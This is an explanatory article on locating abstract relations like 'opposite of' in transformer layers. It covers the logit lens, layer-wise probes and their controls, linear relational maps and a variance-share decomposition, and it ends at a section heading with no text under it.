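# Locating abstract relations in the layers of transformer language models

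## Relations, layers and four meanings of "located"

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It processes the text in a fixed number of steps, called layers, and most current models have a few dozen. Given "The opposite of hot is", a competent model continues with "cold". Somewhere between the first layer and the last, it has to determine that the next word should be an opposite rather than, say, a synonym. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, have tried to find where this happens. The question is of scientific interest, and it also matters in practice because anyone who wants to steer a model by altering its internal state has to choose which layer to alter.

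### The residual stream and the logit lens

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token occupies one position. For every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers). The vector starts as $h_0$, the stored embedding of the token. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result:

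$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{block}_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $l$ is the layer number and $\text{block}_l$ is the computation that layer performs. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \text{block}_k(h_{k-1})$$

so the vector at any layer is the original embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add and do not overwrite, information "persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it", a subspace being some set of directions in the vector. They saw hints that deletion happens: some neurons write roughly the negative of what they read. Persistence is still the default. If layer 6 writes "opposite of" into the stream, a measurement at layer 15 will usually find it there too, and finding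 it at layer 15 is no evidence that layer 15 put it there or does anything with it.

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which yields one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The vector has the same length at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying this final step early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the trick in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, under the name logit lens:

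$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(h_l)$$

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the model's actual output, from layer $l$ onwards, as $W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(h_l + \sum_{k>l} \text{block}_k(h_{k-1}))$. The logit lens sets the sum to zero, so it gives the output the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing.

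On GPT-2 the results looked sensible: sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of the right general kind, then good guesses. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, however, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, a large error. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often just the input token. Their replacement, the tuned lens, first applies a linear correction learned for that layer to the vector.

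Failing to find an answer with the logit lens also proves little. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the lens to five families of prompts in Gemma-2-2B and got no correct answers from any layer up to 15. Yet for sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," a small network trained on the same vectors recovered the next item more than 90% of the time by layer 5, so the information was present in a form that the output matrix does not pick up.

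### Relation, argument and answer

The prompt "The opposite of hot is" involves a relation, an argument and an answer, which are easy to confuse. The relation is "opposite of", a pattern that can link many pairs of items. The argument is "hot", the item to which the prompt applies the relation. The answer is "cold". A relation is also an operator when it serves as an instruction for the model to carry out. In "hot and cold are opposites", the relation is not an operator, because the sentence mentions it without giving the model anything to apply it to.

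A measurement may track any of the three, and its name often doesn't make clear which. One of Billa's families, "word transform", contains 506 prompts that ask for opposites, plurals and past tenses. Logit lens accuracy for it peaks at layer 24. Because the score counts correct answers, this peak locates answers such as "cold", not the relation "opposite of". A classifier meant to detect the relation may instead detect the argument. It can separate "opposite of" prompts from "capital of" prompts by the arguments alone, since adjectives follow one phrase and place names follow the other. Researchers can guard against this by holding the argument fixed while they vary the relation ("the opposite of hot", "a synonym of hot"), and then holding the relation fixed while they vary the argument.

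Much of the operator may also never appear in the stream. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes attention heads, the parallel units that carry information between positions, whose weights turn "hot" into "cold", "true" into "false" and "north" into "south". A model with such a head might need only a signal that directs the head to the right word. The weights would then form the opposite, and a search through activations would find only the signal and the result.

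### A layer number is half an address

In each block, attention copies information from one position to another, and then a feed-forward network (the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. In the models discussed here, attention cannot copy from later positions. So in "The opposite of hot is", the vector at "opposite" cannot contain anything about "hot" at any depth. The vector at "hot" can combine information about both words. The vector at "is" can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next word.

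Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this flow of information for factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used two models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, and about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. Over a window of nine layers in GPT-2, or five in GPT-J, they stopped the last position from attending either to the argument's tokens or to the remaining tokens, which express the relation. Blocking attention to the argument in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the argument does.

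The argument's own position, by contrast, holds facts about the argument. When Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40 onto the vocabulary, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". At the same depth, the last position already holds the relation, and it later extracts the fact it needs from the argument's position.

The contents of a single position also change from layer to layer. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the logit lens to the last token of factual prompts in Mistral-7B. At layer 2 the resulting tokens were meaningless. At layers 7 and 16 some of the top tokens named the relation, and at layer 27 the top token was the correct answer. These are only four sampled layers, so the result shows the order of the changes but not the exact layers where they happen.

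Studies that average over positions lose all of this. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), for instance, applies classifiers to the mean of all token vectors at each layer, so a high score at some layer could come from the relation word, the argument or the last token.

### Four things the claim can mean

Suppose someone reports that "opposite of" is at layer 12, at the last token. There are four claims they might be making, each with its own kind of evidence:

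1. An observer can read the relation there. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on that layer's activations, can tell "opposite of" prompts from others.
2. The relation accounts for much of the variance there. Across a designed set of prompts, a large fraction of the differences between activations goes with differences in relation. That fraction is the relation's variance share.
3. The model's output depends on it there. Removing the relation's component (ablation), or putting in the activation from a run with a different relation (activation patching), changes the answer.
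4. Changing it there changes behaviour as intended. Push the activation towards "synonym of" and the model gives a synonym of "hot", with its other abilities intact.

None of these guarantees the next. A probe can succeed if the relations separate along a single direction, which may account for very little of the variance in a vector of 2,304 numbers. A factor can also account for most of the variance without later layers using it.

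Even in very small models, probes can read information that the model barely depends on. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) used networks with two layers and one attention head, trained on nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested, but ablating the directions they found made almost no difference to performance. Blocking the one attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket wrecked performance. The evidence from a large model is similar but less stark. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for whether a statement is true. Ablating features chosen with the help of their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, about three times as often as ablating the features that best matched the probe's direction.

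"Readable" can mean readable by a trained probe or by the model's own output matrix. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compares the two on a syntactic task, identifying the understood subject of a verb. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 1.000, while the output matrix and the model's actual answers both scored 0.792. Relying on the probe alone would therefore overstate how reliably the model performs the task.

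Steering needs a little more machinery. The basic step, in the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) with the indices for layer and position dropped, is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A common recipe for $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. The model's weights stay as they were. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect depends on the state the vector meets and on what the later layers compute from it. The residual equation makes this explicit. If the vector goes in at layer $l$, the final state becomes

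$$h'_L = h_L + \alpha v + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \left[\text{block}_k(h'_{k-1}) - \text{block}_k(h_{k-1})\right]$$

The term $\alpha v$ passes directly to the output, and the sum collects the responses of the layers in between. For a fixed $v$ and strength, the direct term is the same wherever the vector is added, so any difference between layers must come from those responses, or from the fresh $v$ that researchers usually extract at each layer. Reading a layer does not show how later layers will respond.

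In Billa's experiments, a simple trained classifier was right more than 93% of the time at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the lowest, but steering at the early layers did not change the probability of the target word. Such high accuracy at the lowest layer probably reflects the words of the prompt more than anything the model has computed from them.

### Comparing models, and how alike the middle layers are

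Layer 20 is near the top of a 26-layer model but below the middle of a 48-layer one, so researchers compare layers across models by normalised depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers ($l/L$). Billa reports that the logit lens finds no answers in the first 70% to 80% of depth in four models with 26 to 32 layers. *Steering Awareness* (2025) injects its vectors at about two-thirds of depth, at the final prompt token.

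Conventions for calculating relative depth vary slightly. Many programs count layers from zero, and *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* accordingly divides the layer number by $L-1$. Layer 24 of a 26-layer model then has a relative depth of 0.96, compared with 0.92 when dividing by $L$. This one-layer difference matters only for claims about single layers.

There is some reason to doubt that a relation enters the residual stream at one particular layer. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual vector in the Pythia models. The first and last layers turned it by close to a right angle, while the layers in between made small turns of similar size. For 99.6% of tokens in Pythia-410m, the path resembled an idealised one that turns by 0.45 radians (about 26 degrees) at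 every middle layer. Deeper models made proportionally smaller turns. Liu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many middle layers approximate a similar transformation, each with its own errors, and that the errors partly average out. If a relation enters the stream in this way, many layers each contribute a little of it, and the difference between a peak at layer 14 and one at layer 13 or 15 may not be meaningful.

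The updates in Liu and colleagues' data are similar in size, but successive updates point in largely unrelated directions. Similarity between the accumulated vectors is even weaker evidence that the layers are similar, because addition produces it automatically. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compute a score that runs from 1, when the states at all layers are alike, to $L$, when they are all distinct. Even if every layer wrote something unrelated to the others, the score would be $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured scored lower than that, largely because real updates are correlated, but they warn against concluding that the layers are idle.

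Exchanging layers is a more direct test. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) overwrote one layer's weights with another's in GPT-2-Medium and measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.036 for layers 4 and 5, against 2.60 for layers 0 and 1. But in Qwen3-8B, two tests of redundancy chose different layers to remove. Removing the layer that looked most redundant by similarity of activations raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%. Removing the layer chosen by swapping the positions of two layers raised it by only 2.5%.

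Liu and colleagues allow that neighbouring layers may form groups, each with its own function. They gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the argument, and restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that gathers information about the Space Needle and a later one that extracts the city. Recovery fluctuated from layer to layer within each group, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence for locating a function in a group of layers than in a single layer.

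## What classifiers trained on each layer show

Probing takes the least effort of the ways to look for a relation. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on each layer without changing the model, then plots accuracy against layer. The curve usually doesn't directly show where the relation is, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the relation, and because one curve can support several answers about which layer holds it.

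### Building a relation probe

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* uses a typical method. It takes 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a database of links between English words, for each of four relations: synonyms (happy, joyful), antonyms (happy, sad), hypernyms, where the second word is more general (dog, animal), and hyponyms, where it is more specific (dog, beagle). It adds 1,000 random pairs as a fifth class. It then puts every pair into three sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", which gives 15,000 labelled prompts. None of the sentences names the relation, so the probe has to infer it from the two words.

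They then ran the prompts through the model, stored the activations at each layer, and fitted a separate logistic regression for each layer. It gives every relation $r$ a list of weights $w_{l,r}$ and a constant $b_{l,r}$, and converts the activation vector $h_l$ into probabilities:

$$p(r \mid h_l) = \frac{\exp(w_{l,r} \cdot h_l + b_{l,r})}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{l,r'} \cdot h_l + b_{l,r'})}$$

Fitting the probe adjusts its weights until the correct relation gets a high probability on the training prompts. For a new prompt, the probe predicts the relation with the highest probability.

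The last step is to score these guesses on prompts that were not used to fit the probes. This matters because a probe has enough adjustable values to fit almost any labels in its training set, including wrong ones. A vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe for five classes has 5 × 4,097 = 20,485 adjustable values, and the training set contained about 12,000 prompts. The researchers held back a fifth of the pairs for testing and made sure that no word occurred in both sets, because a probe could otherwise just learn that "happy" is often in an antonym pair.

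### Which token vectors the probe sees

A prompt has one vector per token at each layer, and a logistic regression needs a single vector. One option is to average over all $T$ tokens (mean pooling):

$$\bar{h}_l = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{l,t}$$

The other common option is to take one token, usually the last. The two options can give very different profiles for the same model and prompts.

A probe trained on the mean of a prompt's token vectors can distinguish "The opposite of hot is" from "The synonym of hot is" before the model has computed anything. The mean includes the vector at "opposite" or "synonym" at every layer, and at layer 0 that vector is just the word's embedding, so the probe's accuracy starts high. A probe trained on the last token starts at chance because both prompts end in "is", and its accuracy rises only after attention has brought information over from the earlier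 words.

Pooling also loses information. In a twenty-token prompt, one informative token makes up a twentieth of the mean. At layer 0 the mean ignores word order, so swapping "dog" and "animal" in a sentence leaves the vector unchanged. A pooled probe can't identify which word is more general until later layers have mixed information between positions.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared these choices on the same passages in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They probed for reasoning operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, in solutions that language models had written to problems from two datasets, one of mathematics problems and one of questions that require a theorem. These operations are closer to operators than to relations between words, but the probing problem is the same. GPT-5 labeled each passage with one of eight operations. The labels are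 noisy, and matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages.

When the probe saw a single token from each passage, the operations became easier to separate from the early to the middle layers. When it saw the mean over the passage, separation was often stronger from earlier layers onwards. In Llama-3-8B, averaged over layers 10 to 28, the pooled probe reached 0.958 and the middle-token probe 0.910. (The score is AUROC, the probability that a passage with the target operation ranks above one without it, so chance is 0.5.)

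The difference seems to come from cue tokens. Jeong and colleagues scored every token in a passage separately and found that the scores varied a lot in early layers and less in the middle ones. In early layers, a few telling tokens carry most of the signal. An average over the passage includes those tokens, but a single token from the middle of the passage may carry little of the signal. By the middle layers, the model has spread the signal over the passage. Both kinds of profile are valid and reflect different stages of this process.

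### One curve, several locations

Suppose a model has four layers, and a probe for two relations scores as follows:

| Layer | 0 (embedding) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The peak is at layer 3, a normalised depth of 0.75. The first layer above 0.9 is layer 2, a depth of 0.50. A third summary is the centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by the accuracy $a_l$:

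$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_l l \, a_l}{\sum_l a_l}$$

Here it is 9.38 / 4.16 = 2.25, and dividing by 4 gives a depth of 0.56. So the same five numbers give the relation a depth of 0.50, 0.56 or 0.75.

The peak at layer 3 is fragile because it leads layer 2 by only two of the 200 test prompts, and another sample could easily reverse that. The threshold result is more stable, but 0.9 is arbitrary, and a threshold of 0.75 would have given layer 1.

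The stability of the centre of mass is misleading, because accuracy is never close to zero and so every layer contributes to the average, whether or not the relation is readable there. A probe at chance everywhere has its centre of mass at exactly 0.50, and a probe with a sharp transition is not far from that either. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, a two-relation probe that is at chance throughout the lower half and perfect throughout the upper half has a centre of mass of 0.59. With five relations, where chance is lower, it is 0.67. Subtracting chance from every accuracy helps, and would move the example in the table from 0.56 to 0.66.

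*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* reports both peak depth and centre of mass. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy averaged over layers, then their accuracy at the best layer. Guessing at random among the five classes would score 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | GPT-2 (12 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonymy | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
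| Hyponymy | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.74 |

The centres of mass were near 0.5 for every relation in every model. The peaks varied, with no consistent order among the relations, and their confidence intervals were mostly wide. The researchers conclude that there are no unique "relation layers", and the data support this well. They also conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers, but this is much less clear, because a flat profile also has a centre of mass near 0.5, whatever its height.

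For synonymy in Llama, probe performance must have varied little across layers. The best layer is only 0.02 above the average of all 32, so at most one layer can have been at chance. Probing can't locate a relation in particular layers if it detects the relation about equally well in all of them.

As a control, Jeong and colleagues labelled passages of a *Harry Potter* novel with five discourse functions, such as question and assertion, and trained the same kind of probe on them. Its average score across layers was 0.551, barely above chance, and the peaks for the five functions were scattered across layers 2, 3, 11, 22 and 23. For the reasoning operations, the average was 0.936, and six of the eight peaks lay between layers 16 and 22. When peaks for different labels fall in similar layers, they are better evidence of a location than any single peak.

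### The relation or the relation word

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. They trained probes on the model's activations at the last token before the full stop. Linear probes were almost perfect and did no worse than nonlinear ones. The relations were linearly readable at all three layers in the main results (8, 16 and 24).

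A probe can succeed simply because the prompt contains the word "above". Attention could copy that word's identity to the end of the sentence within the first few layers, and the probe would then succeed at every later layer. Its accuracy therefore can't distinguish a model that represents one thing being over another from a model that only stores which preposition appeared. Near-perfect scores also hide other changes with depth. In a three-dimensional projection, the directions for "above" and "below" were 43 degrees away from being exact opposites at layer 8 and only 12 degrees away at layer 24, although they didn't become closer to opposites in the full activation space. Some relations that a probe could read were also hard to use for steering. Pushing the model towards "behind" worked in 5 of 100 attempts.

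Researchers have several controls against this kind of mistake, and they rule out different things.

**Shuffled labels.** The researcher randomly reassigns the relation labels, then retrains and retests the probe. Accuracy should drop to chance. If it doesn't, the test set probably shares material with the training set, or the scoring is faulty. Jeong and colleagues did this 1,000 times, and probes trained on the true labels did significantly better in all 96 combinations of model, operation, token choice and metric. But this control can't show whether a probe detects the relation or only the relation words, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to both.

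With mean pooling, layer 0 is little more than a list of the words in the prompt, so a probe's accuracy there shows how well it can do from the words alone. Only an improvement over that accuracy can reflect something the model has computed. (Some studies use "layer 0" for the output of the first block, which can't serve as this baseline because the model has already begun processing the words.) The baseline is nearly useless for a last-token probe. If all prompts end in "is", the probe will score at chance at layer 0 even when earlier words give away the relation, and its accuracy may rise in later layers only because the model has copied information about those words to the last token.

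A classifier trained directly on the text serves the same purpose for any choice of token. Jeong and colleagues trained one on word counts, which scored 0.849 for Qwen3-8B, against 0.937 for the probe on pooled activations. For the two other models, the scores were 0.854 against 0.895 and 0.802 against 0.899. Word counts alone achieved between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the probe's improvement over chance. The activations do contain information that word counts don't capture, but a reader who saw only the 0.937 would badly overestimate how much.

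Some of that extra signal appears in words that don't indicate the operation. The researchers compared the vectors of common tokens such as "of", "so" and "the" across passages with different operations. The vectors were mixed together in early layers, separated by operation in the middle-to-late layers, and mixed again at the final layer. When the researchers stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, its score for the right operation fell, so some of the signal comes from the preceding context. It could still come from a cue word a few positions back.

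**Held-out vocabulary.** The most convincing control is to test a probe on words that were not in its training data. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, did this with patterns of repetition. They used two vocabularies with no words in common, so the rule ABBA appears as "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third. They trained probes on each vocabulary and tested them on the other. There were six rules, with 20 prompts per rule in each vocabulary.

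A probe can't pass this test by recognising words. In Qwen3-8B, the probe was most accurate in the middle layers, where a second probe became worse at identifying the last visible word. Four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families showed the same qualitative pattern.

The six rules are AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB, so the three words of the unfinished example narrow the choice to two. A probe that detected only the repetitions in those three words would score 0.50, well above the chance level of 0.17. Only a score above 0.50 requires information from the completed examples.

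Unlike the other studies, Zhang and colleagues also probed the update that each layer adds, $h_{l+1} - h_l$, rather than the whole residual stream. A probe on the stream can detect information added by any earlier layer, so its accuracy tends to rise and stay high. A probe on the updates can fall again once layers stop adding information about the rule, even though the rule remains readable in the stream. The middle-layer peak is therefore more informative about where the model computes the rule. The decline in word identity likewise applies only to what the middle layers add, and the stream may still contain the words themselves.

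Tests of a probe should hold out sentence wording as well as vocabulary. The WordNet experiment used new test words but put them in the same sentences used in training. When the researchers tested Llama's probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", average accuracy across layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, while accuracy at the best layer rose from 0.84 to 0.92. On bare word pairs, the average was 0.55 and the best layer reached 0.74. The flat profile across layers was therefore partly due to familiar wording. With new wording, some layers still gave good results and others failed, which is what one would want from a method for locating relations. The 0.92 should be read with some caution because the study scores each relation separately, so a probe that labeled every pair "antonym" would get a perfect score for antonymy.

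Even when the test uses new words and sentences, part of speech can still help a probe. WordNet has antonyms for adjectives but no hypernyms for them, so a probe that detects adjectives has an advantage in identifying antonymy. The researchers also tested whether the probes recognize the direction of a relation, by exchanging the two words and swapping the labels "hypernym" and "hyponym" to match. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernymy and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponymy. A probe that had identified the more general word should have done equally well in both orders.

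### Attention heads, and why some relations are easy

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) compares which parts of a model's computation, not only its layers, give the best features for telling relations apart. It uses the validation set of FewRel, a collection of natural sentences labelled by relation. The set covers 16 relations, such as "mother" and "crosses" (a bridge crosses a river). The model saw a sentence with both names blanked out and had to fill them in. The probe used features from the position just before the model wrote the second name. It was trained on five examples of each of five relations, so chance accuracy is 20%.

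For Llama 3.1 8B the accuracies were:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Output of each attention head, kept separate | 91.1% |
| The same, passed on through the MLP | 90.0% |
| Full attention state | 86.8% |
| Full MLP state | 85.9% |
| Each head's output from the first name only | 64.6% |

The ranking was similar in the other three models. The low score in the last row is consistent with the results of Geva and colleagues, who blocked attention and found that the last position gets the relation mainly from tokens other than the argument.

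Keeping the heads separate helps only with enough examples. With one example per relation, the full attention state scored 58.9% and the separate heads 42.8%. Separate heads give the probe many more features, so accidental matches are more likely when it has only one example. The study doesn't show how accuracy varies by layer, because the probe could choose features from heads throughout the network. Its results do suggest that relations are harder to decode from the sum of all heads, which enters the residual stream, than from the individual heads.

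When the probe had to choose among all 16 relations, its performance varied widely between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100%) was 99% for "constellation", 40% for "part of", and between 41% and 48% for "spouse", "mother" and "child". The three family relations all link people to people, whereas "constellation" applies to stars. A probe that recognised only what kind of thing the sentence was about would do very well on "constellation" and badly on the family relations, so argument type probably explains part of the gap. Popovič and Färber found that precision was lower for relations with many possible answers and for relations whose pairs also have other links between them, but they couldn't separate the possible causes.

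They also checked whether the probes relied on telltale words by tracing each decision back to the tokens that supported it. A token's support correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with how characteristic the token was of the predicted relation, and 5% to 8% of errors looked like clear cases of following a cue word. These results are only partly reassuring, because nearly half of the supporting evidence still fell on characteristic words, and errors reveal little about a shortcut that usually gives the right result.

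### Reading the answer from the argument

An older line of work examines whether the argument's vector is enough to give the answer. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) modelled a relation as an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from argument to answer, and called this map a linear relational embedding. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2024) describes the method and builds on it.

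In "Paris is located in the country of", let $s$ be the vector at "Paris" at some layer, and let $F(s)$ be the vector from which the model predicts "France". $F$ stands for everything the model does in between, and it is not linear. Near a particular argument $s_i$, though, a first-order approximation holds:

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i (s - s_i) = J_i s + \left[ F(s_i) - J_i s_i \right]$$

The matrix $J_i$, the Jacobian, contains the model's own derivatives: how much each number in the output changes for a small change in each number of $s$. Averaging $J_i$ over several arguments gives a matrix $W$, and averaging the bracket gives a constant $b$. The estimated map is

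$$R(s) = \beta W s + b$$

where the factor $\beta$ corrects for derivatives that come out too small. If $R$ then predicts the model's answer for cities that played no part in the averaging, the relation is approximately linear for those arguments. Unlike a probe, the map needs no training, and a few examples are enough.

The method also works only up to a certain depth. The vector at "Paris" can affect the prediction only through attention in the layers above it. In the factual prompts that Geva and colleagues studied, attention in the middle-to-upper layers carried the needed information from the argument to the last position. Beyond that point the derivatives shrink, and at the final layer they are exactly zero because no attention remains. The map must therefore stop working at about the depth where this transfer ends, which is not the depth at which the model represents "located in the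 country of".

Chanin and colleagues took the argument's vector from about halfway through each model, at layer 17 of 32 in Llama2-7b and layer 14 of 28 in GPT-J. They inverted the map to find the direction in that vector that corresponds to an answer such as "France." Used as classifiers, these directions picked the right answer 81% of the time in Llama2-7b, compared with 73% for an ordinary linear classifier. They were more accurate when the map predicted the answer's vector at layer 21 than at the final layer, where a comparable version scored 74%. A linear map apparently captures the last layers' computation less well.

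*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) replaces the derivatives with a trained probe, which makes it practical to cover every layer. For each relation, the older method took about 30 minutes for a single layer, while the probe took about 40 minutes for all layers. The probe is again a logistic regression. It is trained on the activations for a sentence alone, such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie", to predict the probabilities the model would give to "past", "present" and "future" if asked for the tense. As a baseline, the researchers also trained it on randomly permuted activations.

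The experiment used four questions, about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe predicted the model's own answers on language and tense well from the early layers. For subjectivity and truth, its predictions improved with depth and were best in the middle layers. At layer 16 its F1 was 0.98 for language and 0.88 for subjectivity. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar pattern except for subjectivity, where it gave the same answer for nearly every sentence, so the probe had little to predict.

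This order makes sense because individual words identify the language, and verb forms or a word like "yesterday" often indicate the tense, while judging truth requires the model to combine the parts of the sentence. But two surface properties and two abstract ones, in two models, are a small basis for a general rule. The profile also doesn't locate a relation in the sense of "opposite of". The probe's input contains no question, so there is no relation in the prompt to find. The sentence is the relation's argument, and the probe finds the layer at which the answer becomes readable from it. That answer may be wrong. On subjectivity, Llama did slightly worse than always choosing the more common label, and the probe learned to predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

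Even this profile can change with the wording of the question. Valer's group asked about truth in three ways, allowing the answers "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" or "Yes/No". The choice made no difference for Llama at any layer, but it changed Gemma's scores substantially, most of all in the early layers.

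## What the share of activation variance shows

The share of activation variance measures how large the difference between relations such as "opposite of" and "synonym of" is within a layer's activations, which a probe's accuracy doesn't show. It needs no trained classifier. A researcher runs the model on every combination of relation and argument, then calculates how much of the variation in the activations is associated with the relation, how much with the argument and how much with the particular combination. This is analysis of variance (ANOVA), a statistical method for experiments with several factors, applied to vectors.

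### Dividing an activation into effects

Take $m$ relations and $n$ arguments, with one prompt for each of the $mn$ combinations. Let $h_{ra}$ be the activation for relation $r$ and argument $a$ at one layer and one token position. It is the sum of four vectors:

$$h_{ra} = \mu + \rho_r + \tau_a + \gamma_{ra}$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average over all the prompts. The relation effect $\rho_r$ is the distance and direction from the grand mean to the average for relation $r$, and the argument effect $\tau_a$ is the same for argument $a$:

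$$\rho_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_a h_{ra} - \mu, \qquad \tau_a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_r h_{ra} - \mu$$

The interaction $\gamma_{ra}$ is the remainder. For "the opposite of hot", it is the part of the activation left after removing what all the "opposite of" prompts share and what all the "hot" prompts share.

By construction, the relation effects sum to zero over the relations, the argument effects sum to zero over the arguments, and the interaction sums to zero over either. The terms are therefore orthogonal, in the sense that their inner products cancel over the whole design. For the relation and argument effects:

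$$\sum_{r,a} \rho_r \cdot \tau_a = \Big(\sum_r \rho_r\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_a \tau_a\Big) = 0$$

The products with the interaction vanish in the same way, so the squared lengths simply add up:

$$\sum_{r,a} \|h_{ra} - \mu\|^2 = n\sum_r \|\rho_r\|^2 + m\sum_a \|\tau_a\|^2 + \sum_{r,a} \|\gamma_{ra}\|^2$$

Dividing each term on the right by the total on the left gives three variance shares that sum to one. The relation's share is

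$$S_{\text{relation}} = \frac{n\sum_r \|\rho_r\|^2}{\sum_{r,a} \|h_{ra} - \mu\|^2}$$

More factors create more interactions. For example, *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits activations for calendar prompts by three factors.

Dividing the variance this way requires a balanced design, with the same number of prompts for every combination of relation and argument. Otherwise the averages for "opposite of" and "synonym of" cover different mixes of arguments, the cross terms don't cancel, and the variance can't be divided uniquely. The requirement also limits which relations a researcher can compare. "Opposite of" can't be paired with "capital of", for example, because "the capital of hot" makes no sense. Relations that don't share arguments cause the same problem here as they do for a probe, because the differences between their arguments are counted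 in the relation effect.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a layer has only three numbers, and the grand mean is zero. The relation moves the first number by 1, the argument moves the second by 2, and the interaction moves the third by 1:

| Relation | Argument | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| opposite of | hot | (1, 2, 1) |
| opposite of | large | (1, −2, −1) |
| synonym of | hot | (−1, 2, −1) |
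| synonym of | large | (−1, −2, 1) |

Every activation has a squared length of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The relation's share is 1/6, the argument's 4/6 and the interaction's 1/6.

If the argument effect doubles, so that the second number is 4 or −4, the squared length becomes 1 + 16 + 1 = 18 and the relation's share falls to 1/18. The model's representation of the relation has not changed. The first number is still 1 for "opposite of" and −1 for "synonym of", so a probe that reads it is still right every time. Choosing two arguments that differ more, or moving to a layer that holds more detail about the arguments, could lower the relation's share in this way.

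The relation's share also leaves out some of what depends on the relation. Changing "the opposite of hot" to "a synonym of hot" moves the activation from (1, 2, 1) to (−1, 2, −1), which changes both the first and third numbers. The relation effect includes only the change in the first number, which is the same for every argument. That is the right part to measure for an abstract relation, but the activation can still depend on the relation when this effect is small.

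### What the interaction contains

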